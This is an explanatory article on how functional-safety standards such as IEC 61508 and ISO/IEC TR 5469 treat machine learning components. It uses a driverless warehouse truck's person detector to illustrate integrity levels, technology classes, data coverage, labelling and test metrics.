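# Design and testing requirements for accepting machine learning systems in safety-relevant applications

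## What safety standards demand and why learned systems fit them badly

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Examples include a valve that opens before a pressure vessel bursts and a circuit that stops a press when a hand crosses a light beam. The field's main generic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Committees for machinery, process plants and nuclear power have built their own standards on it.

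IEC 61508 was developed for software whose behaviour an engineer specifies in advance and then checks, but a machine learning system learns much of its behaviour from data. Engineers, assessors and regulators disagree about the grounds for accepting such a system where a wrong output can injure someone. Some would rely on conventional protection around the model, others on a controlled development process, a safety case or measured performance.

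The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition, whose scope clause addresses artificial intelligence, closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the likely publication date.

### A truck that must stop for people

A driverless truck carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. A camera on the front feeds images to a neural network (a mathematical function with very many adjustable values) that detects people. When the detector's output indicates a person in the path, the truck brakes.

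The moving truck is a hazard, a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Detecting a person and stopping is a safety function, meaning that it brings the equipment to a safe state when a given hazard arises. The function includes the camera, computer, network and brakes. ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2023), the standard for driverless trucks, has one clause on detecting people in the path and another on testing that detection. ISO (2026) already has a revision in draft.

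Safety functions fail in two ways. A random failure comes from wear or decay, as when a brake relay sticks. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary entry, explains that engineers can't predict when such a failure will happen but can often predict the rate, which lets them calculate probabilities. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in specification, design or process, and recurs whenever its conditions recur. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, gives a particular combination of inputs or an environmental condition as typical triggers. If a programmer sets the truck's detection zone a metre too short, every truck in the fleet has the same flaw, and a second identical computer on board would make the same error.

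Missing a person in one image is not necessarily a failure of either kind. In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, Egawa and Mariani (2022) distinguish an error, which is a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one, from a failure, in which a unit no longer does what its users require. If the detector misses a person in one frame but finds them in the next, a twentieth of a second later, the truck may still stop in time.

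According to IEC (2022), an overview of the standard, designers in the 1970s worried mostly about random hardware failures, but as systems grew more complex they had to consider systematic failures too. The overview cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. Faulty specification was the primary cause in 44 percent of them, design and implementation in 15 percent, and installation in 6 percent, so about two thirds of the failures originated before the equipment entered service. The sample is small and covers only chemical plants and machinery, but the findings explain why the standard puts so much weight on getting the specification right.

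### Integrity levels, and why software has no failure rate

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least strict, to SIL 4. Each level sets a band of permitted dangerous failures, measured as a probability of failure each time the function has to act (per demand) if that is once a year or less, and as a rate per hour for functions that act more often. The per-demand bands below come from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, and the hourly bands for SIL 1 to SIL 3 come from Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a page on the machinery standard. The hourly band for SIL 4 runs down to the floor in the draft third edition of part 1 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), which the drafting committee considers the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

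| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The last column is the inverse of the probability of failure per demand. In an IEC example, an unprotected plant would kill one person about every ten years. A safety function with a risk reduction factor of 80 lengthens that interval to about 800 years and leaves the severity unchanged. Such a function may fail on one demand in 80, a probability of 0.0125, which falls in SIL 1.

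People step in front of the truck many times a shift, so its safety function belongs in the hourly column. If the risk assessment calls for SIL 2, the upper limit is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. At that rate, one truck running round the clock would fail dangerously about once in 114 years, and a fleet of a hundred about once every fourteen months.

The hourly figures that Pilz lists are limits on random hardware failures. Relays and memory chips wear out at rates that engineers can estimate. A programming flaw has no inherent failure rate. It causes a failure every time certain conditions arise, and only then, so the failure rate depends on how often those conditions occur in a particular warehouse.

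IEC's part 1 states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still lets a maker claim the target failure measure for a safety function once the maker has met all the standard's requirements. For software, the grade therefore reflects how rigorously it was developed. An annex to IEC's part 3 (2025), the companion draft on software, gives guidance on choosing development and checking techniques.

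Inferring a failure rate of, say, 10⁻⁷ per hour from careful work is thus a convention. It rests on what the drafters call experience and judgement from industrial practice, which was overwhelmingly with software that people wrote line by line. The convention lets developers claim that rate only if they have met *all* the requirements, however good the product may be.

### From hazard analysis to acceptance

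Work under the standard follows a fixed order. It begins with hazard analysis, in which engineers search systematically for ways the truck could cause harm and estimate how severe and how likely each one is. The search covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as people riding on the pallets. Engineers consider safer design before added protection, so they first ask whether the truck could go slower or keep to aisles without people.

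Safety requirements address the risk that remains, and each one specifies what the function must do and how reliably. If the truck travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second, it covers 0.75 metres before braking and 1.5²/2, or about 1.13 metres, while braking. The requirement might then be to detect any person in the path at 2.5 metres or more and stop before contact, at SIL 2.

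The engineers divide this requirement among the camera, computer and brakes, then refine the computer's share into an architecture, a detailed design and code. They test in the reverse order, starting with single software modules, then the assembled software, then the software running on the real hardware. Each test traces to a requirement, and each requirement to a hazard, so a reviewer can find the evidence for any line of the specification.

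Verification checks whether the system meets its stated requirements. Validation checks more broadly whether the system is safe and fit for its intended use, for instance by running the truck in the warehouse itself. (Machine learning engineers also use "validation" for a different activity, tuning a model on held-out data.) Finally, people with a set degree of independence from the developers carry out a functional safety assessment.

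Several parties then have to accept the result, and each makes a different decision. The maker decides whether the truck is fit to sell. An assessor, often from a certification body, judges whether the evidence meets the standard; IEC does not certify products itself. Regulators rarely examine individual machines this way, but IEC notes that they treat international standards as a benchmark of accepted good practice. The operator accepts the truck for a particular site. In process plants, according to ABB, the operator also sets the target integrity level before the supplier designs anything, and later tests whether the equipment still meets it. For mobile robots, a new American standard covers the user's responsibilities in daily operation, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

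All of them need some idea of how much risk is tolerable, and four yardsticks are in common use.

- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP): the maker or operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.
- *Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB): a new system must be, taken as a whole, at least as safe as the comparable system already in use.
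- Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM): a new system may add only a small fraction to the lowest background death rate of any age group.
- Positive risk balance (PRB): an automated system must cause less harm overall than people doing the same task.

The same driverless truck can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A truck that injures slightly fewer people than forklift drivers do has a positive risk balance. It still fails GAMAB if the older driverless truck it replaces had a better safety record, and it fails ALARP if a cheap extra sensor would prevent most of the remaining injuries.

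### Where the detector departs from the sequence

The detector gets its behaviour from training. Developers collect images from warehouses, and people label each one as showing a person in the path or no person. A program repeatedly runs these training data through the network, scores the outputs against the labels with a formula called a loss function, and adjusts the network's values, called parameters, to improve the score. The developers hold back other images as test data, to measure how the finished network performs on images not used to set its parameters. The labels on the test images serve as the test oracle, the source of right answers against which a tester judges the outputs, so a wrong label makes a wrong output count as correct.

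ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives the most direct account of why such a component fits the standards badly. Its grading of uses and technologies, covered in the next section, decides whether a learned component may enter a safety function at all. According to the report, engineers can treat much of the detector, including the processor, the compiled code and the software libraries under the network, much as they would in any other system. The difficulty lies in the neural network's parameters, which are too many and too tangled for anyone to tell from reading them what the component will do. Clause 9.2 lists five problems this creates for verification and validation.

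The first is that no complete specification exists beforehand. The requirement to stop before contact still stands, but a hand-written detector would also need lower-level requirements defining a person in terms of the image. Nobody can write these well enough to cover a worker kneeling half behind a pallet, which is why developers use training instead. The choice of training images and the loss function take the place of these requirements. A tester who wants to trace the detector's behaviour on kneeling workers therefore finds a few hundred pictures instead of the written requirement the standard expects. If the detector misses a kneeling worker, it is hard to tell whether the developers specified the wrong thing or built it wrongly. This gap is a concern because many of the 34 British incidents began with the specification.

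The behaviours of a learned system are also hard to separate. In conventional safety software, each identified risk has its own countermeasure, and engineers try to design these so that they do not interfere with each other and can be tested one at a time. The truck's network has no separate part for detecting kneeling workers. If developers add images of kneeling workers and retrain it, they change parameters that the network also uses to detect people who are standing or carrying boxes, so detection of those people may get better or worse. After fixing one hazard, developers therefore have to re-examine the evidence on all the others, and they cannot trace each hazard to its own countermeasure and test.

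Code coverage is less informative for a typical image network than for ordinary software. In ordinary software, the structure of the program roughly matches the structure of the problem. If the specification treats slow and fast travel differently, the code has a branch for each, and a tester who has exercised both branches has learned something about both cases. In a typical image network, every picture passes through the same sequence of arithmetic, so one photograph of an empty aisle can execute every line of code without showing how the network handles people. The number of possible images is only part of the difficulty. A hand-written vision program faces just as many, but its tester can tell from the code which images the program will treat alike.

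The report's fourth problem is unpredictability. The word is slightly misleading, because the computation is usually deterministic and the same image gives the same output every time. However, small changes in the image can change the output in ways no one foresaw. A system might detect a worker in a grey jacket at three metres but miss the same worker at two and a half, when a strip of glare falls across one shoulder. This looks like chance to the warehouse staff, but it counts as a systematic failure because it stems from fixed parameters, and it will recur whenever glare and jacket line up in the same way. The conventional approach, which applies probabilities to hardware and rigour to software, does not easily accommodate a flaw that is systematic in origin but looks random in use.

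Finally, conditions can change after the training data are collected. If the warehouse fits new lamps, or winter brings hooded coats, the incoming images start to differ from those the developers used, which TR 5469 calls data drift. In concept drift, the right answer for the same image changes. For example, if the operator raises the truck's top speed, a person at 2.5 metres may now be too close for a safe stop. Retraining can often correct for either kind of drift, but it produces a network with different parameters, and the test results in the file are for the old network.

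## How the generic standards decide whether a learned system may be used at all

An assessor has to decide whether the standard allows a learned component in a safety function before anyone examines a detector's training data or test results. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 covers this question in little more than one row of a table, and engineers have disagreed about what that row means.

### One row in the 2010 edition

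Part 3 of the standard, on software, contains tables that grade techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). The fifth row of Table A.2, on software architecture, is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) reports that this technique is graded "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. At SIL 1 the standard is neutral, according to *AI at work* (2021), a paper on technical standards for workplace AI. A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended", but has to justify it during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement.

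Fault correction is also much narrower than AI in general. The explanatory entry in part 7 of the standard, which Braband and Schäbe quote, describes AI-based systems that forecast and correct faults and support maintenance and supervision. It calls these systems very efficient because their rules "might be derived directly from the specifications and checked against these". This reasoning applies to the rule-based programs of earlier decades, in which engineers wrote knowledge down as if-then statements, but not to a neural network trained on warehouse photographs, which has no such rules to check.

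Braband, of the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification body TÜV Rheinland, conclude that the row does not cover AI in the control function itself. The next row, on dynamic reconfiguration, has the same grade, and they take both rows to be about a control system that reacts to its own faults in ways nobody can predict. A detector that looks for people does so as part of normal operation, not in response to a fault in the truck's controls.

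Others read the row as a general ban. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, write that the standard "practically" forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. Citing a companion table of properties that safety software should have, they argue that AI may make it harder to show that software is correct against its specification, free of design faults, simple, predictable and testable. They add that the rail, process and machinery standards derived from IEC 61508 are just as rigid, and that standards for nuclear plants and aircraft also ban AI at high integrity levels. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineering blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, likewise reads the row as advice against any AI above SIL 1.

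These two sources disagree about cars because ISO 26262, the automotive standard, does not mention AI. Sovrano and Masetti take the omission to mean that AI is allowed, while the Analog Devices post suggests that the advice in IEC 61508 would then apply to cars by default. The rail software standard, EN 50716, is less ambiguous because it has a table row for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". The working group on a draft amendment, *Railway Applications*, plans to add that the table is mainly about safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

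The wording of the 2010 row favours the narrow reading, but even under that reading the truck's maker would need a detailed software specification to claim SIL 2 for the detector, and a trained network has none. The properties that Sovrano and Masetti list are hard to show for the detector under either reading. Braband and Schäbe would still have the assessor analyse the statistical model and set aside part of the function's allowance of dangerous random failures for the model's errors.

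### Usage levels and technology classes

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 uses a grid instead of a yes-or-no rule to assess whether a learned system may be used. One axis is the usage level, which grades how directly an AI component can affect a safety function.

- **A1:** The component is part of a safety-related system, and automated decision-making with it is possible. A detector that brakes the truck belongs here.
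- **A2:** The component is part of a safety-related system but cannot make the function's decisions. An example is a network that checks whether the camera lens is dirty.
- **B1 and B2:** Engineers use AI only during development, for instance in an offline tool. The level is B1 if automated decision-making is possible in the function they develop with it, and B2 if it is not.
- **C:** The component is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the function has to act. A learned route planner that sends trucks down busy aisles would do this.
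- **D:** The component is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have segregated it and constrained its behaviour. A network that reads pallet labels on an isolated computer would qualify.

A component's nominal function does not always determine its level. If the lens check is the only way to detect an obscured camera, failing to detect a smear on the lens can be as dangerous as failing to detect a person. TR 5469 therefore allows the evaluation of a diagnostic function to vary with how much safety depends on it.

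The other axis is the technology class, which grades how far engineers can show that the component is safe. In class I, engineers can develop and review the component under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In class III, the existing standards do not work and no known methods achieve that reduction.

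A component that learns from data can still be in class I under TR 5469 if engineers have analysed and verified its learned parameters. For example, suppose engineers fit a formula for the truck's braking distance to a series of brake trials, with one coefficient for speed and one for load. They can compare both coefficients with the physics of braking and verify the result like any other engineering calculation. Neural networks usually fall outside class I because their parameters are too complex for that analysis.

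The following table combines the two axes. The original table has separate rows for levels A1 to C, but their wording is the same.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Engineers can apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Engineers need an "appropriate set of requirements" for the usage level | No adequate set of properties and methods was known in 2024 |
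| D | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply |

The class II cells permit use if the developer adds measures for verification, architecture and process to the existing concepts. Later clauses of the report describe these measures. The requirements are meant to differ between A1 and C, but the table does not specify how. The table gives no way to accept a class III component at any level from A1 to C, so a component that nobody can show to be safe is a problem even when its influence is indirect. Level D is open to every class because the safety argument there rests on the segregation, which is conventional engineering. It is also the only level at which the table allows a component to keep learning in operation.

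The table does not include safety integrity levels (SILs). The hazard analysis still sets them because, according to TR 5469, the level of safety a system needs does not depend on whether it contains AI. But a SIL 1 function and a SIL 4 function can fall in the same cell, so the developer has to work out how much more evidence the SIL 4 function needs.

### Why one product contains several classes

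TR 5469 classifies the layers of a detector separately, from the trained network down to the chip. C++ libraries can be class I, because a reviewer can examine them under the software part of IEC 61508. Deep learning models are more likely to be class II or III.

A matrix multiplication routine does the same job in any application, and a tester can check its output against a calculated answer, but has no such answer for checking a single parameter of the network.

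This division saves work, since an assessor can handle most of the code in the usual way and concentrate on the network. It also makes it easy to overrate a certificate. TR 5469 contrasts TensorFlow, a commercial framework for training networks, with TensorRT, a certified program that converts trained networks to run on the truck's computer. Certification of the converter supports the claim that the truck runs the network its developers trained, but provides no evidence that the network can detect a kneeling worker. The safety assessment still covers all the elements, so a maker cannot submit the class I layers and leave out the network.

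### The truck's detector, alone and beside a scanner

Suppose first that the camera is the truck's only means of detecting people. The detector's output triggers the brakes with no other check, so its usage level is A1. The libraries, compiler and processor can be class I. The network is class II if the developers can identify methods that would show it achieves the risk reduction required at SIL 2, and class III if they cannot. The maker can still seek acceptance with a class II network, though the requirements are demanding. If the network is class III, an assessor who follows the scheme has no basis for accepting the truck.

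The truck could also carry a certified laser scanner, a conventional device that measures distances with a sweeping beam and stops the truck whenever something enters a set zone. If the scanner meets the whole SIL 2 requirement by itself, the camera can be used to recognise people further away and slow the truck early. The scanner still stops the truck if the detector misses someone. The detector therefore moves to level C, which according to TR 5469 includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable.

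The unchanged network may also move to a different class, because class II requires methods that achieve the *necessary* risk reduction, and much less is now necessary. The developers no longer have to show that the detector meets SIL 2, only that it cannot interfere with the scanner and that the truck is acceptably safe without it. A network that belonged in class III as the sole protection could therefore belong in class II as a supplement. If it remained in class III, adding the scanner would not be enough, because the table has no class III route at level C either. The maker would have to reach level D by removing all of the detector's influence on the truck, perhaps by having it only record near misses.

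The lower level holds only for hazards that the scanner covers. Many scanners on trucks sweep a flat plane near the floor. If the hazard analysis shows that a worker leaning out from a shelf could be struck above that plane, and the maker relies on the camera to prevent this, the detector is at A1 for that hazard. A safety function is defined for a specific hazardous event, so the same component can have different usage levels for different events. The detector would also return to A1 if the maker let it shrink the scanner's zone whenever it detects no one, because missing a person could then disable the protection meant to make the miss harmless.

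### What the third edition changes

TR 5469 marks the disputed row on fault correction only as under review. The drafts of the third edition of IEC 61508 bring the technology classes into the standard itself. The draft of Part 4, on definitions, that IEC circulated in February 2025 added a set of terms for "software technology classes".

The draft of part 1 (IEC, 2025) uses these classes to define the standard's scope. The standard applies directly to class I software, and to class II software in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate technical specification. The clause does not mention class III software, although a note allows the SIL concept for the *hardware* that runs software of any class. A maker could thus claim a SIL for the random failures of the truck's processor but have no route under the standard for the class III network running on it.

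The draft of part 3 is worded differently. In the version on the British Standards Institution's comment page, *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the scope clause states that the document does apply to class I. The clause then lists "software technology class II and III" after a semicolon, with references to their definitions but no verb or condition. TS 22440 appears only in a note. If "does apply" carries over to these two classes, part 3 covers even class III networks without further requirements. If the drafters accidentally omitted "does not apply", part 3 excludes class II, which part 1 allows.

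The conflict between the drafts seems more likely to be an editing error than a dispute over policy. Part 1 contains another error, as it cites clause 3.2.17 of part 4 for one of the class definitions, but the contents list of the part 4 draft gives that number to a term about checking the output of software tools. Part 1's version is the better guide to what the committee intended, because it is a complete rule and gives TS 22440 a clear function. But a maker who relied on the drafts would find two different answers on whether the truck's network is in scope.

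The public summaries of the final text do not show whether the mismatch between parts 1 and 3 survived, because none of them reproduces the scope clause. For part 1, IEC lists a scope "clarification" on artificial intelligence among the main changes, in nearly the same words as the 2025 draft. According to that summary, the requirements related to AI, human factors and security are limited to the hazard and risk analysis, with further references to external guidance. The two clauses it cites concern human factors and security. The new edition therefore seems to limit its coverage of AI and leave most of the substance to other documents. Neither the part 3 summary, by IEC (2026), nor the one for part 2, on hardware, mentions the technology classes among the changes.

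The summary for part 3 mentions new guidance on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition, this phrase refers to general-purpose software that engineers configure with application data, such as settings for a particular plant, rather than to machine learning. That wording alone does not show that the guidance provides a way to accept trained networks.

IEC has not yet published the third edition, and its entry for part 1 still listed it as in development after the final vote closed. Until it is published, the 2010 edition stays in force, including its row on fault correction.

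### The unfinished companion document

Everything the new edition would allow for class II depends on TS 22440. The proposal for it, BSI's *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, argues that industries find it hard to adopt AI because the existing generic standards do not comprehensively address its use in safety-critical systems. A joint working group is writing the specification, with AI specialists from one committee and functional safety specialists from the committee responsible for IEC 61508.

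TS 22440 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing and checking safety functions. Part 1 contains the requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 worked examples. According to DIN, the German standards body, part 1 is meant to be used with the applicable functional safety standards. A maker with a class II component would thus need both TS 22440 and IEC 61508.

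ISO and IEC registered parts 1 and 2 as projects in May 2024, and DIN's listing still describes part 1 as a project. Comments on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 10 April 2026 according to IEC, or 11 April according to the ISO/IEC listing. National bodies can still ask for substantial changes at this early stage, so the examples showing engineers how to apply the requirements are not yet close to final.

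### How much weight the scheme can bear

TR 5469 is a technical report and presents the grid as an "example" of a classification table. The certification company Nemko notes that the document offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements. An assessor can therefore use the scheme to organise a discussion with the truck's maker, but cannot certify that the truck complies with it. The document's status is easy to misjudge from a catalogue, since VDE's entry for the German adoption, *DIN ISO/IEC/TR 5469* (2025), lists it under "Standard, valid".

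TR 5469 provides methods only for AI in guards and protective devices, not for AI that makes a design inherently safer or informs users. If the maker used a learned planner to keep trucks out of aisles where people walk, and counted that as inherently safer design, the report would provide no method for judging the planner.

The line between classes II and III poses a deeper difficulty. A component is in class II if it is possible to identify methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction, but whether such methods exist for the truck's detector is much of what the acceptance decision has to settle. The class is therefore more a summary of that decision than an input to it. Two competent assessors could disagree about the class of the same network under the same test plan, and the definitions would give no way to tell which of them was wrong. A new verification method could also move a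 network from class III to class II.

Under this wording, the class also depends on the integrity level. The necessary reduction is far greater at SIL 3 than at SIL 1, so the same network could be class II for one function and class III for another. A report from the German ExamAI project, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), considers a more explicit arrangement in which standards could have separate tables for particular kinds of AI, with safety measures that depend on the SIL. Measures for AI at a given level should then be as effective as the traditional ones for programmed software. This would give developers firmer instructions than "appropriate set of requirements". But the traditional measures are not backed by measured failure rates either, so the comparison would still rest on expert judgement.

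The argument for the report is that it had to come before any requirements. In 2010 the standard had a single row on AI and no terms to distinguish a label reader from an emergency brake. If the committee had gone straight to binding rules, it would have had to choose methods before agreeing on which uses and technologies needed them. The proposal for TS 22440 makes this case by listing the report's contributions, including the classification, the relevant properties and risks, and a comparison with IEC 61508's software requirements. It adds that the drafters of ISO PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles, had already drawn on the report.

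This justifies the report's tentativeness better than it justifies building the report's classes into the scope of a binding standard while the line between them is still a matter of judgement. Under the draft of part 1, whether IEC 61508 covers the truck's network at all depends on whether the network is placed in class II or class III. TS 22440 could fix this by stating what evidence puts a component in class II. If the third edition appears first, it will refer makers of class II systems to requirements that are not yet available, and the truck's maker and assessor will have to reach their own agreement.

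## What the generic standards ask of data, design and tests

Later clauses of ISO/IEC TR 5469 give developers a procedure for determining the "appropriate set of requirements" for a class II component. The procedure also produces the criteria an assessor uses to accept or reject the component.

### From properties to acceptance criteria

The procedure divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, learning from data and human knowledge, and producing outputs. For the truck's detector, this means collecting warehouse images, training the network, and running it on the camera's pictures. At each stage, developers name the properties they want and break each into topics. They look for methods that address each topic and set criteria for accepting the results, with a metric and a threshold where they can. Finally, they use these criteria in an overall argument that the truck meets a general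 principle for acceptable risk, such as ALARP or GAMAB.

Annex B of TR 5469 applies the procedure to a driverless warehouse truck whose cameras trigger a protective stop. The network estimates the distance to everything in the picture rather than classifying people, and conventional code turns the distances into a three-dimensional view and checks it for a safety violation. This makes the right answer easier to define, because a laser can measure the true distance to an object, whereas someone has to judge whether a half-hidden worker counts as "a person in the path". The drawback is that such a truck probably stops as readily for a stray carton as for a person.

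The annex lists six properties for this network, among them robustness and domain shift (whether the truck's surroundings differ from those in the training data). It works through only verifiability, and only for the output stage. Developers have to define what counts as a correct output and what range of inputs to test. They then measure performance per pixel, per image, per sequence of images and over the whole data set. They must also relate the results to existing standards for safety sensors, get an independent review, and decide in advance what counts as complete verification.

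These criteria specify kinds of evidence, such as a test plan and an independent review, but none contains a number, and the annex sets no limit on how often the network may fail. The annex still places the network in class II because methods exist for every property, although it does not show that those methods would achieve the necessary risk reduction.

The missing step is deriving a threshold from the hazard analysis. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tracks such steps. Each broad requirement leads to a narrower one with a metric and a threshold, and then to a test with a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. By default, if a requirement needs a test but has none, the verdict on the whole specification is inconclusive. For the truck, "stop for people" might become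 "miss no more than a stated share of crouching workers at 2.5 metres". The software can record whether the detector stayed within that share, but not whether the share is low enough. Unless the project supplies its own logic, the add-on for neural networks in the version that Arief and colleagues tested records a pass without evaluating the criterion.

### Four questions about the data

TR 5469 ties the data to the hazard analysis. Developers first set the boundaries of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the truck has to work. They then answer four questions:

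1. Does every hazard scenario have matching data?
2. Do the test data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario?
3. Are there enough data, and diverse enough data, for each variation?
4. Do the results stay stable under changes that a person would consider harmless?

A simple set of test conditions for the truck could look like this.

| Condition | Values in the test set |
|---|---|
| Posture | Standing, walking, crouching, leaning out from a shelf |
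| Lighting | Full lamps, dim aisle, glare, flickering lamp |
| Clothing | High-visibility vest, grey jacket, hooded coat |
| Hidden by a pallet | Not at all, partly, mostly |
| Distance | 2.5 metres, 4 metres, 6 metres |

The values come from the hazard analysis. If engineers find that the truck could hit someone crouching to pick up a box, "crouching" has to appear under posture, and the test set needs images with that value. To find scenarios that engineers might overlook, Annex C suggests published hazard lists, records of similar systems, brainstorming with users, and odd cases from early trials. The data check still covers only the scenarios identified in the hazard analysis. If nobody thought of a worker lying on the floor after a fall, the data could satisfy all four questions without any such image.

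Covering the variations is harder because they multiply. The table allows 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations, and a real list would have many more conditions. TR 5469 recommends combinatorial testing, a method from ordinary software. In its pairwise form, every pair of values from different conditions, such as "crouching" and "glare", has to occur together at least once. The table contains 115 such pairs, and 16 well-chosen combinations include them all.

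Pairwise coverage may not reveal a failure that depends on three values. For example, the detector might miss a worker only when a grey jacket, glare and a distance of 2.5 metres coincide. The table contains 387 groups of three values, and each combination covers ten of them, so 16 combinations cover at most 160 and leave more than half untested. Annex C accepts pairwise coverage for the middle of three requirement levels and suggests stricter coverage, such as groups of three, for the highest. It does not link these levels to SILs, so the truck's maker and assessor have to agree on which level applies to SIL 2.

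Each combination also needs enough images that differ from one another. Testers learn little about other people from five hundred pictures of one volunteer crouching on one afternoon. According to TR 5469, the number of images needed depends partly on how much risk reduction the hazard analysis requires and on how complex the surroundings are. Developers also examine how they collected the images, since every crouching worker might come from the same well-lit aisle. The wording of this question is too ambitious, because it calls for data that give "complete coverage of the possible states of the system after training", while a later clause describes testing all outcomes as infeasible. In practice, developers can only aim to cover the conditions they have listed.

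To check stability, testers can take a labelled image, brighten it slightly or shift it by a few pixels, and see whether the detector's output changes. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which needs no new label because the tester already knows how the change should affect the answer. A failure is informative, but a pass is weak evidence on its own, because a detector that misses a crouching worker in every version of the image would also pass.

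The four questions concern only the data. TR 5469 acknowledges that a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training produces the intended behaviour, so testers still have to measure how the finished network behaves.

### Independent test data and reliable labels

A network can score well on the images it was trained on but poorly on new ones, a fault called overfitting. TR 5469 therefore calls for independence between training and test data. Developers can enforce this through project rules, tools that block access to the test set, or testing by a separate team or organisation.

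How developers divide the data matters as much as who holds them. If they film a worker for a minute and assign the frames at random, nearly identical pictures end up in both the training and test sets. The test then measures how well the network has memorized that worker. Dividing by recording day, or better by warehouse, gives a more realistic score. Even then, if one team wrote the list of conditions for both sets, any posture missing from the list is missing from both.

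Developers can also use cross-validation, in which they train several models on different subsets of the training data and score each on the part they held out. This helps detect overfitting, but all the images come from the same collection. In back-to-back testing, testers run two versions of a system on the same inputs and compare the outputs, which helps when there are too many images to label. But TR 5469 warns that if both versions learned from the same training data, the comparison probably does not address the questions about scenarios and variations. For example, if the training data contained no kneeling workers, both networks may miss one and classify the aisle as empty.

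Labels need the same care, since the document lists wrong labels among the main causes of errors in learning. Wrong labels also distort test results. If people mislabel one test image in 200, a perfect detector scores 99.5 percent, while a detector that has learned the labellers' mistakes can score 100 percent.

Annex B includes a labelling arrangement for a car's camera. Two people label each image independently, and a third labels a random 10 percent. A written policy covers awkward cases such as partly hidden objects. Comparing the labels catches individual mistakes, because the labellers disagree about them, but it can't catch a bad policy. If the labelling policy for the truck is to ignore anyone more than half hidden, all three labellers will mark a worker kneeling behind a pallet as "no person". The network learns to ignore that worker, and doing so counts as correct in the test. An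 assessor should therefore treat the labelling policy as a safety requirement.

### Why accuracy alone is not a safety measure

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. Developers use it to follow the progress of training, but TR 5469 warns that it is generally not enough to ensure safety. A single accuracy figure does not show which errors the network makes, as the invented results below for 10,000 test images illustrate.

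| Image shows | Images | Output "person" | Output "no person" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No person | 6,000 | 30 | 5,970 | 99.5% |
| Person standing or walking | 3,900 | 3,880 | 20 | 99.5% |
| Person crouching | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| All images | 10,000 | 3,960 | 6,040 | 99.0% |

The detector is 99 percent accurate but misses half of the images with crouching people. These are one image in a hundred, so missing all of them would lower its accuracy by only another half a percentage point.

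Accuracy also gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed person. Suppose a second network makes 180 false alarms and misses 15 standing or walking people and 5 crouching ones. Its 200 errors make it only 98 percent accurate, so a developer who chose by accuracy would pick the first network, which is more dangerous because it misses 70 people rather than 20.

The figure also depends on the mix of images. If testers raised the number of crouching people from 100 to 2,000 and the first detector still missed half, its accuracy would drop to 91 percent with no change to the network. TR 5469 recommends this kind of enrichment for rare events with severe consequences, so that their share of the data reflects their risk rather than their frequency. But it also notes that statistical claims about a network's errors assume test data similar to the data in use, and an enriched set breaks that assumption.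 The truck's developers can deal with this by reporting a miss rate for each condition and then weighting the rates by how often each condition occurs in the warehouse.

Scores for single images also do not show whether a detector misses each worker in random frames or misses some workers in every frame. Suppose the camera takes 20 pictures a second and the detector misses half of the images with crouching people. If the misses are random, the chance of missing a worker in ten frames in a row, or half a second, is about one in a thousand. But the detector may instead miss some workers in every frame because of their clothing and the light. This is a real possibility because successive frames look much alike. Only a test on whole sequences can separate the two cases, which is a good reason for the sequence-level measures in Annex B.

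### Simulators and physical tests

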